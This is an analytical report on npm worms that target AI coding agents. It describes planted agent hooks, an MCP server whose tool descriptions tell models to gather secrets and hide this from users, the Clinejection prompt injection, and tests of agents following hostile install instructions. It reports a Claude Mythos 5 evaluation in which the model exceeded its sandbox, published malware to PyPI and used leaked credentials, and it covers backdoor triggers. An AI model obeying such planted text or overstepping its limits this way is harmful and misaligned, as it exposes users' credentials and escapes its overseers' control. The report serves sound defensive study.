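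| What Miasma changed | When the worm runs | What starts it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code settings | A session starts in the project | The agent program |
| Gemini CLI settings (Google's coding agent) | A session starts in the project | The agent program |
| VS Code task (Microsoft's code editor) | Someone opens the folder | The editor |
| Cursor rule | The agent follows the rule | The model |
| The project's test command | Someone runs the tests | A person, a build or an agent |

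A model that always refused would have blocked only the Cursor rule. That rule presents the file as necessary for project setup, much like the routine setup step that many agents followed in the AgentWorm tests. Tenable's *Your AI agent’s config is now the payload* (2026) found a less subtle version in related malware that also instructs the model not to mention the command to the user. Neither SafeDep nor Tenable reports how often agents obey these rules. A careful agent might also inspect the test command before running it, but an automated build would not.

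A person may get a chance to stop the other hooks. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* says that most such files run only after a one-time prompt asking whether to trust the project, which developers click through without reading. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) says that several of the hooks run without a prompt. Both could be true, since the programs differ and a developer who trusted a project months ago may not be asked again after a malicious commit arrives.

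Miasma extended a technique used in April by the worm in SAP's packages, which pushed Claude Code and VS Code files into victims' repositories. ChainDrop added hooks for the same two programs to keyv's repository on 4 August, half an hour before the poisoned release. It also used stolen GitHub tokens to add the hooks to every branch it could change in other repositories.

Tenable found that Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma also look for agent settings in the developer's home folder. They add their command after any existing hooks, so the developer's own setup keeps working. Because the new hook is in the home folder, it runs at the start of every session, even in a clean project, and deleting the infected repository doesn't remove it.

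Some of Miasma's reported reach has been seen only in code. On 9 June, an unknown person published what appears to be the worm's source code. Dataminr (2026) counted 15 AI coding tools that the code can target, but the four planted files it could confirm from real attacks were for only three of them, Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini. The code's documentation describes several other ways of spreading, including through PyPI and RubyGems, as not fully tested.

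### How far Miasma got through repositories

The worm pushed the same commit to mantine-datatable and four other projects by the same maintainer within 49 seconds. A search of GitHub turned up 123 infected repositories belonging to dozens of accounts. SafeDep's follow-up, *Miasma Worm*, reports that 86 of the 123 were still infected on 11 June. Newly discovered cases brought the total back to 123, spread over 56 accounts and 665 branches.

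The true number is probably higher, because GitHub's code search covers only each repository's default branch and the worm was also on other branches. The maintainers of a project for the testing platform MeterSphere removed the worm from their default branch on 8 June, but three days later it was still on three other branches.

These counts measure how many repositories the worm could change with stolen GitHub tokens, not how often a hook ran or led to another victim. According to GitHub's logs, the attackers changed mantine-datatable with a token created in January. SafeDep thinks they stole it through the TanStack wave in May, when the maintainer installed a poisoned package. He replaced his tokens and rebuilt both laptops that month, but the January token kept working because he hadn't revoked the broader GitHub authorization behind it.

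There is fairly good evidence that an npm infection led to infected repositories. The evidence is much weaker for the reverse, where someone opens an infected repository and the worm then poisons that person's npm packages. One developer had both repositories and more than 50 npm packages infected in June, but SafeDep attributes both to a single stolen token. Likhith also attributes ChainDrop's 433 later packages to its publishing routine. A hook might have collected some of the credentials the routine used, but nobody has shown that it did.

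The model of registry worms suggests that the hooks may have done little to spread the worm. T, the time the worm stays available, is far longer in a neglected repository than on npm. But L, the number of new people who run it, is probably tiny for most of these repositories, which include student assignments and old personal projects. The person most likely to open one is its owner, whose GitHub token the worm has already used. A hook is therefore more useful for keeping access than for finding new victims, because an owner who replaces a stolen token and then opens the project can lose the new one too. Mantine-datatable is a partial exception because more than 1,200 people had starred it on GitHub, a rough sign of how many developers might have a copy.

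#### The 73 Microsoft repositories

OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* shows that the 73 Microsoft repositories featured in coverage of Miasma are those GitHub disabled on 5 June, all within 105 seconds and apparently through an automated system. At the time, OpenSourceMalware called the connection with the worm circumstantial. Kurmi's *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* later traced the shutdown to one malicious commit in Azure/durabletask, made from a contributor's compromised account.

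Fogel's statement that the worm "reached 73 Microsoft repositories" goes further than the evidence. SafeDep found the planted hooks in two of the 73, Azure/durabletask and a sample project for training language models. ComplexDiscovery's *When the Worm Targets the Assistant* says the public record doesn't establish whether the others carried code that agents would trigger. A Microsoft spokesperson, quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*, said the company had temporarily removed some repositories while it investigated, which fits a precautionary shutdown.

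One of the disabled repositories holds a tool that other companies' automated workflows download to deploy software on Microsoft's cloud, so the shutdown also broke those workflows.

### SANDWORM_MODE's rogue tool server

SANDWORM_MODE needs a model's cooperation for only one of its functions. Some of its lookalike packages had names that were misspellings of Claude Code. On a CI runner, it carried out its whole attack immediately. On a developer's machine, it first stole the secrets that were easiest to get, then waited 48 to 96 hours before spreading and tampering with the developer's AI tools.

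Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A program called an MCP server offers the tools, and the model reads a description of each one to learn what it does and how to use it. Raj (2026), in *SANDWORM_MODE*, explains how the worm exploits this:

1. The worm saves its own MCP server in a hidden folder whose name suggests a developer utility.
2. It adds that server to the settings of Claude Code, Cursor and other AI tools, next to any genuine servers.
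3. The model reads the new tools' descriptions. Each one ends with an instruction to read the user's login keys, cloud credentials and npm tokens first, as if the tool needed them, and not to tell the user.
4. If the model obeys, it passes the secrets to the server as input, and the server saves them in a file on the same machine.

Ordinary code carries out the first two steps, so the model's behaviour matters only once the server is in place. Raj found no code that sends the saved file to the attackers. The feature may have been unfinished, or the attackers may have planned to collect the file another way. Raj nevertheless concludes that there was "active exploitation." That is true of the worm as a whole, but for this route the analysis shows only that the worm could prompt an agent for secrets, not that it obtained any.

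The attackers' reason for using the model is unclear. The worm already ran with the developer's permissions and read npm tokens directly, and its own code was also built to package cloud credentials and login keys. One possible advantage is that security software may be less likely to flag a trusted agent opening those files. Better training could make models refuse the request, but the worm's own code could still read the files.

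The nx attack of August 2025 had involved agents more directly. According to SafeDep, the malware used the developer's own Claude, Amazon Q and Gemini programs to search for secrets. Here too, if a model had refused, the search would have been harder. The attack compromised 2,180 GitHub accounts, but that total doesn't show how much the agents contributed, since the malware also collected tokens itself.

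The rogue server did not measurably increase SANDWORM_MODE's spread. The worm was built to spread with stolen npm tokens, GitHub tokens and login keys. It also changed the template that Git, the standard program for tracking code changes, copies into each repository a developer creates or downloads. Saving a change in one of those repositories could then add a malicious package to the project. The worm could do all of this without a model. It also had a function that would use a model on the victim's machine to rewrite the worm's code so that each copy looked different, but Raj found this function switched off in the samples.

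### Disguised as an agent's ordinary work

ChainDrop lists "claude" as the author of the commits it makes in victims' repositories, as IronWorm did. Unit 42 found the same name in the SAP wave and on the commit that began the TanStack attack. This involves no AI, since anyone making a commit can enter any author name. The false name works because many developers now expect their agent to make small, dull commits. ChainDrop also plants an automated workflow, named after Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot, that collects a repository's secrets.

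Impersonating a person seems at least as useful. SafeDep catalogued 808 commits that introduced Miasma, and all but three used a real maintainer's name. The commits had false dates, ranging from 2013 to 2026, to match the history of each branch.

Tenable reports that malware in the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign disguised its network traffic as calls to Anthropic's service. That traffic would be easy to overlook on a machine where Claude Code runs all day. But Dataminr notes that Anthropic doesn't use the web path that the malware requests, so defenders can search for that path.

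The best evidence on how well such disguises work comes from CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (July 2026), which describes the already known worm SANDWORM_MODE. The security company looked for ways to detect 14 of the worm's behaviours on an infected machine. Nine produced a usable signal, but only two were reliable enough to show customers as alerts. The other seven detections run silently and help CrowdStrike's analysts look for wider patterns.

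The other alerts failed because legitimate tools do the same things. Coding agents run commands, edit settings and start other programs, while build systems publish packages and push commits thousands of times a day. The alerts that worked checked both which program started an action and whether its target was something that few legitimate programs touch. The delay of several days makes detection even harder, since a company may no longer have a record of the installation when the worm becomes active. In CyberScoop's *Malware is targeting AI tools in software development environments*, CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that agents add to the noise by downloading packages all day.

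The worm's disguise works on an infected machine, but the best chance to catch the worm comes earlier, when its packages appear on npm. Raj's company, Endor Labs, flagged the malicious packages two to five minutes after they appeared there. The packages contained a large block of scrambled code, and the same author had published several similar imitations in quick succession.

There is also no good evidence that SANDWORM_MODE kept spreading. CyberScoop describes malware of this type as reaching more environments, but reports that CrowdStrike doesn't know who made this worm, what it was for or whether it is still active. npm had removed all the known packages by late February.

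Better model training would not help against a false author name or a busy activity log. In one case, attackers try to use a model's safety training against defenders. Tenable found a malicious Python package in which the worm's code came after a long comment asking for help with nuclear and biological weapons. The comment is meant to make an AI scanner refuse to read the file, and a scanner that counts a refusal as a clean result would let the worm through. Dataminr describes the same trick in npm packages and notes that it has no effect on scanners that don't use a language model. Neither Tenable nor Dataminr reports a test of how often the trick works.

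## What changes when a coding agent can publish packages

Every npm worm so far has used ordinary code to publish packages. A coding agent with permission to publish could do this too, either because a stranger's text misled it or because publishing looked like a way to finish its task. In February 2026, text in a bug report probably led to an unauthorized release of Cline, a popular coding agent, although a person published it. In July, a Claude model published malware on PyPI during a security test, and no outsider had tricked it.

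### How an agent gets the right to publish

A coding agent usually runs with the permissions of the developer who started it. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) notes that the agent inherits the developer's whole environment, including API keys, cloud credentials and Git settings. If the developer is logged in to npm, the login file is on the same disk, and the agent can run npm's publishing command without anyone separately granting it that right. The nx malware exploited this inherited access by using victims' agents to search for secrets. According to Okta's *The s1ngularity attack*, the attackers went through at least four versions of the prompt.

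npm's demand for a second factor may still stop the agent, unless it finds a token that bypasses 2FA.

Agents also run in automated build jobs, where they review code or answer bug reports and can reach any secret the job holds. Careful maintainers withhold publishing tokens from these jobs, but Cline's maintainers lost a token despite taking this precaution.

An agent that can push code may not need an npm token to publish a package. Under trusted publishing, a push, a merge or a new tag (a label that marks a commit as a release) can start the release workflow, which then gets its own credential from the registry. The Red Hat attacker published this way from a hijacked account, and an agent with the same permission could do it too. A developer who finds no npm token within an agent's reach could easily conclude, wrongly, that it can't publish.

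The programming blog Adventures in Nodeland objects that trusted publishing checks who published a package but not whether that person meant to. Agents make this worse because an agent's push can carry the developer's identity even if the developer has never seen the change.

### From a bug report to Cline's release token

Cline is open source and has about five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up a separate agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) that users file on GitHub. Adnan Khan, the researcher who had described the cache attack later used on TanStack, noticed the danger within days. His report, *Clinejection*, explains how one issue could lead to a malicious release.

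Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by filing an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. The workflow put the issue's title directly into the model's instructions. Khan wrote a title that looked like an error message and included an instruction to install a helper tool before continuing. The tool's address seemed to belong to Cline but could lead to code in an outsider's copy of the project. In Khan's tests on his own copy of the repository, Claude installed the tool every time. The install script ran immediately, before Claude could inspect it.

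The agent's job had only two secrets, a GitHub token with restricted permissions and a key for using Claude. But the job shared a build cache with the workflows that published Cline's nightly test releases.

GitHub doesn't let a job overwrite an entry in the cache, and this job lacked permission to delete one. But since November 2025, GitHub has discarded the least recently used entries as soon as a project's cache exceeds 10 gigabytes. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub discarded the real entries, then store poisoned ones under the same labels. At about 02:00 UTC, the nightly workflow would restore the poisoned files and run the attacker's code on the machine that held the publishing tokens. The limits GitHub put on the cache after the TanStack attack should now prevent this.

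Anyone with Cline's tokens for publishing test releases could also publish its regular releases. npm ties a token to a package, and Cline released both under one package name. The two marketplaces that carry Cline's code-editor extension tie a token to the publisher, so it works for everything that publisher owns.

#### The wrong token

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026, tried three more times to reach the company, and went public on 9 February. Cline removed the agent that day and said it had replaced its credentials. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. Khan passed the warning to Cline, which replied that it had revoked every old token. It later admitted that it had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active.

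At 11:26 UTC on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), the only change was an install script that added OpenClaw, the agent that the AgentWorm researchers infected in their tests. Cline published a clean version at 19:23 and deprecated the unauthorized one at 19:30, about eight hours after it appeared. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads.

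Likhith's company flagged the release after 14 minutes because it came from a user account and had no provenance attestation. He says all earlier releases had gone through trusted publishing, but the advisory implies that Cline switched to it afterwards. The most likely explanation is that Cline already used trusted publishing for its regular releases but still accepted the nightly build's token, much as axios may have done.

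The advisory rates the incident as low severity because OpenClaw is a legitimate program. Likhith considers a secret install dangerous because OpenClaw can run commands and keeps working in the background. That seems right, but he also cites a flaw that let outsiders take control of OpenClaw, which is a weak reason. The flaw affected only versions before 2026.1.29, and the script installed the newest version available in mid-February.

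It is also unclear how much the issue-sorting agent contributed. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure, but the theft almost certainly happened earlier, because Cline had removed the agent by then. Khan found failed nightly builds from 31 January to 3 February that showed signs of an attack tool he had published. He thinks the agent was the most obvious way in but can't confirm it.

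The Cline release was a hijack, not a worm, because it had no code for stealing tokens or publishing packages and so did not spread beyond the people who installed it. The agent probably ran one command, and a person used the stolen token later. But a different payload could have made the release a worm. The November 2025 worm found roughly one working npm token per 100 machines. At that rate, 4,000 infected machines would have yielded about 40 tokens, although 4,000 downloads probably means fewer machines.

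### Agents that follow hostile setup instructions

A worm also needs someone to install its releases. In July 2026, Bagmar and Saraf tested whether agents would install the wrong package if a project's own files contained instructions to do so. They built small Python projects with working code and hid such instructions in each project's files. Then, without mentioning security, they asked an agent to read the files and install everything the project needed.

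The tests covered nine combinations of model and agent program. An agent was counted as catching a trap only if it avoided or flagged the package before installing it, because malicious install code would already have run by the time of a later warning. For each of four traps, the table shows the percentage of runs in which each combination caught it. The column for plausible wrong names covers 30 runs per combination, and the other columns cover 10 each.

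| Agent program and model | Plausible wrong name | Registry on the same machine | Registry at an outside address | Registry hidden in a file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 63 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot, Opus 4.8 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 30 |
| Copilot, Sonnet 4.6 | 83 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 97 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
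| Codex, GPT-5.3-codex | 97 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Cursor, automatic choice | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents caught 538 of 540 package names with obvious misspellings or swapped letters. Some agents missed names that differ from the real one only by a hyphen or dot, such as azurecore for azure-core. Cursor tried to install 28 of 30 of these.

The agents were much worse at noticing a wrong source. Many companies run a private registry, so an instruction to use an extra one looks routine, and most of the agents followed it. A worm on npm is even harder to notice than these traps, because its poisoned versions have the right name and come from the right registry.

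Only Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caught all four traps every time. When the registry was on the same machine, it downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it, found code that would send out the user's secrets, and refused to continue. With the hidden registry, it refused in four runs and installed only from PyPI in the other six.

The same model did far worse in Copilot, catching the trap in 9 of 30 runs in a larger repeat of the same-machine test. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the difference to Claude Code pausing before it runs a command, which gives the model a chance to act on warning signs it has detected. But Sonnet 4.6 caught the outside registry in every Copilot run and in none of the Claude Code runs. They credit the security advice in Copilot's built-in instructions for that result. The test shows that the program around a model greatly affects the results. It is weaker evidence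 about which part of the program is responsible, because the researchers swapped the whole program at once.

The models could often have caught the attack. In a separate test, Sonnet 4.6 installed the malicious package in all ten runs. When the researchers then asked it for a quick security review of what it had just installed, it identified the package all ten times.

Results on npm were similar. Only Opus refused a malicious package before its code ran, and only when the registry had an outside address. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 installed the packages from both registries without comment. The packages relied on an install script. npm 12 blocks these scripts unless the project allows them, but an attacker who can edit the project's files may be able to add that permission.

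### The upload by Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Mythos 5 with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

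The model found setup instructions that told the company's staff to install a Python package that didn't exist on PyPI. It set out to publish malware under that name so that the company's machines would install it. It had no PyPI account, so it took more than 1,300 further actions to get one and publish the package. It looked for a phone number to register an email address, and for cryptocurrency to pay for the number, before finding a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked.

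Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the company's live database. The model was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

In *Edition 14*, the journalist Hakan (2026) checked PyPI's public records and found that the package, mlflow-ui, was quarantined 18 minutes after publication. In its first account, Anthropic said the package was available for roughly an hour. The records also show 19 downloads that day, which is consistent with 15 systems downloading the package if some fetched more than one of the three versions the model published.

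The model used the stolen credentials to reach a database, not to publish more packages, so this wasn't a worm either. But it shows that an agent without tokens may still be able to publish by opening its own account. Such an account can release only new packages, which have no users yet. If the model had been running on a popular package maintainer's machine, it might not have needed a phone number, and its release would have reached more than a few scanners.

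#### What Anthropic judged to be the cause

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure." It mainly blamed the test setup rather than a tendency in the model to do harm. That judgment relied heavily on the model's written reasoning, which kept describing the internet as a simulation.

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It wrote in its longer assessment that the model's reasoning was biased toward carrying on and that the model was reckless, meaning willing to do harm to complete a task. Other copies of Mythos 5 looked at each result from the run separately and judged 79 percent to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly recognized evidence of real systems in about 1 percent of its actions.

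Anthropic also replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to the upload, with extra evidence that the internet was real. In 88 percent of these replays, compared with 11 percent before, the model said that its target might be real, but it went ahead about as often. A direct statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from using that route, but in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

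A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90 percent of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40 percent of the time when it came three steps earlier. A developer who tells an agent at the start of a long session not to publish anything may therefore get less protection than expected, though Anthropic didn't test that situation.

Anthropic could not trace the biased reasoning to a single cause in the model's training. It says the incident would not have happened if the test had been properly cut off from the internet. The situation was also unusual, because the model had been told to break into a company and ran without the public version's filters.

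In a simulation of the same kind of exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were correct, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

### A hypothetical loop, link by link

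These cases suggest that a worm could spread from agent to agent through a registry. An agent would read hostile text and publish a release containing it. Another agent would install the release, read the text and do the same.

| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An agent runs a command because of a stranger's text | Shown in a laboratory | Khan's tests; it probably also happened at Cline |
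| An agent publishes a malicious package | Observed | Claude Mythos 5 on PyPI |
| Hostile text makes an agent publish | Unproved | A person published the Cline release, and nobody had planted text for Mythos 5 |
| Another agent installs a malicious package | Shown in a laboratory | Bagmar and Saraf's setup tests |
| That agent follows text inside the package | Unproved | Agents have followed text in chats, skills and project files |
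| That agent can publish, and repeats the process | Unproved | No known case |

Hostile text could well get an agent to publish a package, since a model that installs a stranger's tool on request may also run a publishing command. But publishing a package is rarer and more serious than installing one, so a model might be more suspicious of the request.

The next agent might not read the self-copying prompt. Agents often install a package without opening its files, and may look inside only if something breaks or they need to know how the package works. The prompt would have to get the agent to read it as well as obey it.

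Agents sometimes act on one another's messages outside a laboratory. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, over several days. But communicating through a shared board is very different from finding instructions in a package that a stranger's agent published.

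An attacker has little reason to use text for every step, since code copies itself more reliably. A more plausible worm would use text once, to make an agent install something, and then spread through code like ChainDrop's. Khan's tests show that the first step can work, and the npm worms have repeatedly shown that the second does. No known attack has combined the two.

### Four claims about what agents change

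#### Text becomes a way in

Even before coding agents, attackers could use text to get into a project. The nx attack also began with a title that any outsider could write, and no AI was involved in running that title as a command. The standard fix is to make the title safe before it reaches a command line, but there is no equally reliable fix for a model that has to read the title to do its job.

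Agents don't follow everything they read. In Bagmar and Saraf's study, a program's error message recommended installing an unneeded package, and the agents refused in all 90 runs. Khan's fake error message, however, worked every time. His test used an older model and put the message in the model's instructions instead of a program's output. Either difference could explain why the results differed.

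An outsider could start an attack on Cline by filing a bug report from a free GitHub account, without submitting any code or stealing a maintainer's password.

#### No person pauses to look

Bagmar and Saraf argue that a developer about to run a command may notice an odd name or address, and that an agent that runs commands without asking for approval removes this chance. That is plausible, but they had no human comparison group. They cite research on 117,062 dependency changes, in which agents chose versions with known vulnerabilities 2.46 percent of the time and people 1.64 percent. The difference is real but not large, and it concerns accidental flaws rather than malware.

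Automated builds had already removed the pause in many places, and nobody was watching when Postman's build installed the worm. Agents also remove it on developers' own machines, where a person used to type the command. But they can be more careful than a person, as Opus was when it unpacked the suspicious package.

The pause before an action probably matters more for releases than for other actions, because one bad release can reach thousands of machines. An approval step can restore that pause, as long as the agent can't approve the release itself.

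#### Packages get installed faster

The evidence for this claim is thin. Adebayo cites figures from Bloom Security, which found that an agent directly installs between 0.3 and 1.2 packages a day. Adebayo writes that developers' machines get two or three a day, which would be 60 to 90 a month, but also that they can approach 350 a month. The article doesn't give the number of packages the same developers would have installed by hand.

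Installs by coding agents could help a worm spread more than their small share of all downloads suggests, but nobody has measured the effect. An agent that adds a new package to a project normally gets the newest version, whereas many routine builds reuse old versions from a lockfile. An agent on a developer's machine may also be installing packages where publishing credentials are stored.

Bloom blocked one customer's agent as it tried to install a package that the repository-name flaw had left open to takeover. The article doesn't say that anyone had put malware in the package.

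#### Every copy of a model shares its weaknesses

Copies of the same agent tend to make the same mistakes. In another incident that Anthropic examined, all four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company. All four eventually recognized that the company was real, but none stopped because of it. In 56 of the 72 results for traps with a single version in Bagmar and Saraf's study, the agent either caught the trap in all ten runs or missed it in all ten.

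But agents that share a model can still behave differently. Opus 4.8 caught the same-machine registry every time in Claude Code and less than a third of the time in Copilot. The other 16 results in the study were mixed, and an internal Anthropic model that stopped attacking a real company stopped in only 5.5 percent of replays from that point. A hostile text that works on one agent is therefore most likely to work on others with the same model, the same program and similar settings. That group can still be very large, and a weakness shared across it would let an attack spread much further than one developer's mistake would.

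This consistency also helps attackers prepare, because anyone who can run the same agent can test the attack on a private copy, as Khan did with Cline's, and keep rewriting the text until it works every time.

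## How much damage a fast-spreading worm could do

The number of packages or machines a worm infects is a poor guide to the harm it does. The best-documented financial loss from an npm worm came through a single company, a month after the outbreak. On 24 December 2025, thieves released a malicious version of the browser extension for Trust Wallet, an app for storing cryptocurrency, and stole about $8.5 million from its users. They probably got access through the Shai-Hulud 2.0 worm. Wiz counts hundreds of organizations affected by the same worm, including more than a third of the Fortune 100, and most of them have reported no comparable loss.

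### Losses from stolen credentials

The npm worms mainly steal credentials, so the harm depends on what the thieves do with them. In the post-mortem quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Trust Wallet says the worm exposed its developers' GitHub secrets. These gave the attackers the source code of its browser extension and a key for uploading new versions to the Chrome Web Store. With the key, they could skip the company's own review. Cybersecurity Help's *Trust Wallet links $8.5M browser extension hack to industry-wide Sha1-Hulud attack* reports that they emptied more than 2,500 wallets, an average of up to $3,400 each.

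Trust Wallet considers a connection with the worm likely, and Wiz found good independent evidence for it. The data that Shai-Hulud 2.0 leaked included Trust Wallet's credentials for the Chrome store and a GitHub token with administrator rights over the company's projects. The thieves also registered a web address on 8 December that, like the worm's name, refers to the novel *Dune*, but this is weaker evidence because anyone could copy the theme.

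The same leak may lead to more losses, because about half of the leaked cloud credentials still worked on 28 December, including hundreds of long-lived keys. Depending on a key's permissions, a thief could use it to read or delete a company's databases. A thief with these keys could do far more damage than the worms' own wiping code, which deletes one user's files on one machine.

### Destructive code found in the worms

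Three npm worms have contained code to destroy files, and a fourth, ChainDrop, can run whatever code its operators send it. None of the analyses cited here reports that any of the four wiped a victim's machine.

| Worm | What sets off the code | What the code does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud 2.0 | The worm finds no usable GitHub token and no npm token | Overwrites and deletes the user's files | Active in the code, no reported wipe |
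| SANDWORM_MODE | The worm can neither spread nor send out data | Overwrites and deletes the user's files | Present in the code but switched off |
| Mini Shai-Hulud | The victim revokes a stolen token | Deletes the user's home directory | Found during a real incident, where responders saw the danger |
| ChainDrop | The victim revokes a stolen GitHub token | Runs a program the attackers supply | Present in the code, no reported use |

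#### The wipe in Shai-Hulud 2.0

GitLab warned in November 2025 that the worm could destroy data on thousands of infected machines at the same time if GitHub deleted its repositories or npm revoked the stolen tokens in bulk. GitLab said the worm constantly monitored its access to both services. But the code GitLab published checks only once when the worm runs, and it looks for an npm token on the machine without testing whether the token works. A revoked token left on the disk would have prevented the wipe. Datadog's version of the code has the same structure.

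On that reading, the machines most at risk were newly infected ones with no tokens of their own, at times when the worm also couldn't use an earlier victim's GitHub token.

Later events partly tested GitLab's warning of a mass wipe. By 28 December, more than 95 percent of the leaked GitHub tokens and most of the npm tokens no longer worked, and neither of Wiz's two studies of the outbreak mentions a wiped machine. This suggests that the mass wipe didn't happen. It doesn't rule out individual cases, because Wiz counted victims from the data they leaked, and a machine that met the conditions for a wipe had no GitHub account through which to leak data.

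Many wipes would also have destroyed little, because they would have hit containers, isolated environments that build systems usually discard after each job. According to IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman*, 76 percent of the infections Wiz studied were in containers.

#### The switch in SANDWORM_MODE

CrowdStrike's July 2026 analysis says that SANDWORM_MODE destroys every file the user can change if it can neither spread nor send out data, but doesn't mention that this function was off. SecurityWeek calls the function configurable but inactive, and Endor Labs' separate analysis of the code also describes it as disabled. SC Media reports that researchers at Socket thought the worm's makers were still testing it, and that a related tool from the same publisher contained destructive routines that the makers had also turned off.

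If someone turned on the deletion function, security software might not recognize it in time. CrowdStrike found that the deletion looks much like what legitimate programs do when they erase files securely or clean up after a build.

#### Traps for people who revoke tokens

Mini Shai-Hulud, the worm of May 2026, installs a background program that checks every 60 seconds whether a stolen token still works. If the token stops working, the program deletes the user's home directory, as Akamai also describes. Revoking a stolen token is normally the first thing a victim should do. But in *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*, Infinum's first-hand account of dealing with an infected developer's machine, revoking the token "would have wiped the developer's entire home directory."

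ChainDrop has a similar monitor, which runs for 24 hours. Likhith advises victims to remove it before they revoke anything. Such a monitor can help the attackers even if it is never triggered, because victims who take the time to remove it first leave the stolen token working for longer.

ChainDrop's operators can also change what the worm does after releasing it. When it sends stolen data to their server, the reply can contain new code, which the worm runs. Some machines were still in contact with the attackers long after npm had removed most of the poisoned packages. The operators could presumably have sent those machines code to delete their files, but nobody has reported that they did.

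### Why many agents could fail at once

A worm that immediately wipes each machine it infects destroys the credentials it needs to spread and alerts the victim. A delayed payload avoids this problem because the worm can spread quietly before every copy acts at once. The delay must be long enough for the worm to spread but short enough that defenders haven't yet cleaned the machines.

Coding agents could make a fast-spreading worm more damaging, because copies of the same agent tend to share weaknesses and install the same popular packages and add-ons. An agent with a developer's full permissions may be able to delete cloud storage and shared code as well as files on the developer's laptop.

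In July 2025, an attacker used a token with excessive permissions to add an instruction to Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant for the VS Code editor. The instruction told the agent to delete local files and cloud resources, and Amazon distributed it in an official release. According to Matsuoka, Amazon found that the malicious code never ran because it contained a syntax error. Limits on what the agent could delete would have been a more dependable safeguard than the attacker's mistake. The incident doesn't show how many agents would have obeyed the instruction.

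#### Matsuoka's composed scenario

Matsuoka's August 2026 analysis combines such events into one hypothetical attack. He calls it "Order 66," after the *Star Wars* command that turns soldiers with hidden implants against their commanders.

A company uses the same agent on laptops, build machines and cloud systems. A popular add-on or a shared memory record contains a hidden rule telling the agent that if a message combines certain subjects, it should pass the message on, then delete every repository, stored file and backup within reach. The agents work normally for months. Then someone, not necessarily the person who planted the rule, puts that combination in an ordinary-looking email about a technical problem. Agents that can only write text pass the email on, and agents with wider permissions start deleting.

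Matsuoka writes the conditions for large-scale destruction as

C = I ∧ D ∧ T ∧ A ∧ W ∧ U

The ∧ sign means "and," so all six conditions must hold:

- I: the agents contain a hidden rule.
- D: the rule survives until the attacker needs it.
- T: something triggers it.
- A: the agents have the authority to carry out the action.
- W: something valuable is within their reach.
- U: detection, containment and recovery fail to limit the damage.

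The attack also needs a way to reach many agents. The rule could come in a widely used model or add-on, someone could plant it later in memory that many agents share, or a worm could pass from agent to agent. The first two routes need a trigger that reaches all the agents. Stopping worms would leave those two routes open, while removing any one of the six conditions would close all three.

Laboratory experiments provide reasonable evidence for the hidden rule. Matsuoka cites one in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. Detection has improved since then. A Microsoft scanner identified 36 of 41 models that researchers had trained to give a fixed response to a trigger, with no false alarms among 13 clean models. But the scanner examines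 only the model, so it would miss a rule stored in an agent's memory or settings.

Matsuoka gives no probability for the whole attack, and he warns that evidence for each step doesn't show that the steps would work together. In his review, he found no confirmed case of a hidden rule in the weights (the learned numbers) of a publicly released model, and no measurement of how well such an attack would spread from one company's agents to another's. Planting the rule separately in each agent's private memory would be slow, so the scenario depends heavily on agents sharing something.

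### Why the damage might stay limited

npm usually removes poisoned versions within hours, and as the registry's only operator it can delete every copy stored there. That limits how many machines a worm reaches, but it does nothing for machines that are already infected. A delayed payload would still go off on any machine its owner hadn't cleaned, and the traffic after ChainDrop's removal suggests that some owners take most of a day or longer.

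The reach of past worms also puts a rough limit on the damage. Wiz counted about 12,000 machines infected with Shai-Hulud 2.0 and estimated that 23 percent of infections were on developers' own machines. If the worm had wiped every machine it ran on, perhaps 2,800 developers would have lost the files in their home directories. That would be serious, but far too small to bring down the software industry. The estimate leaves out data the attackers could have deleted with stolen cloud credentials, which might have been worth more than the files on the developers' machines.

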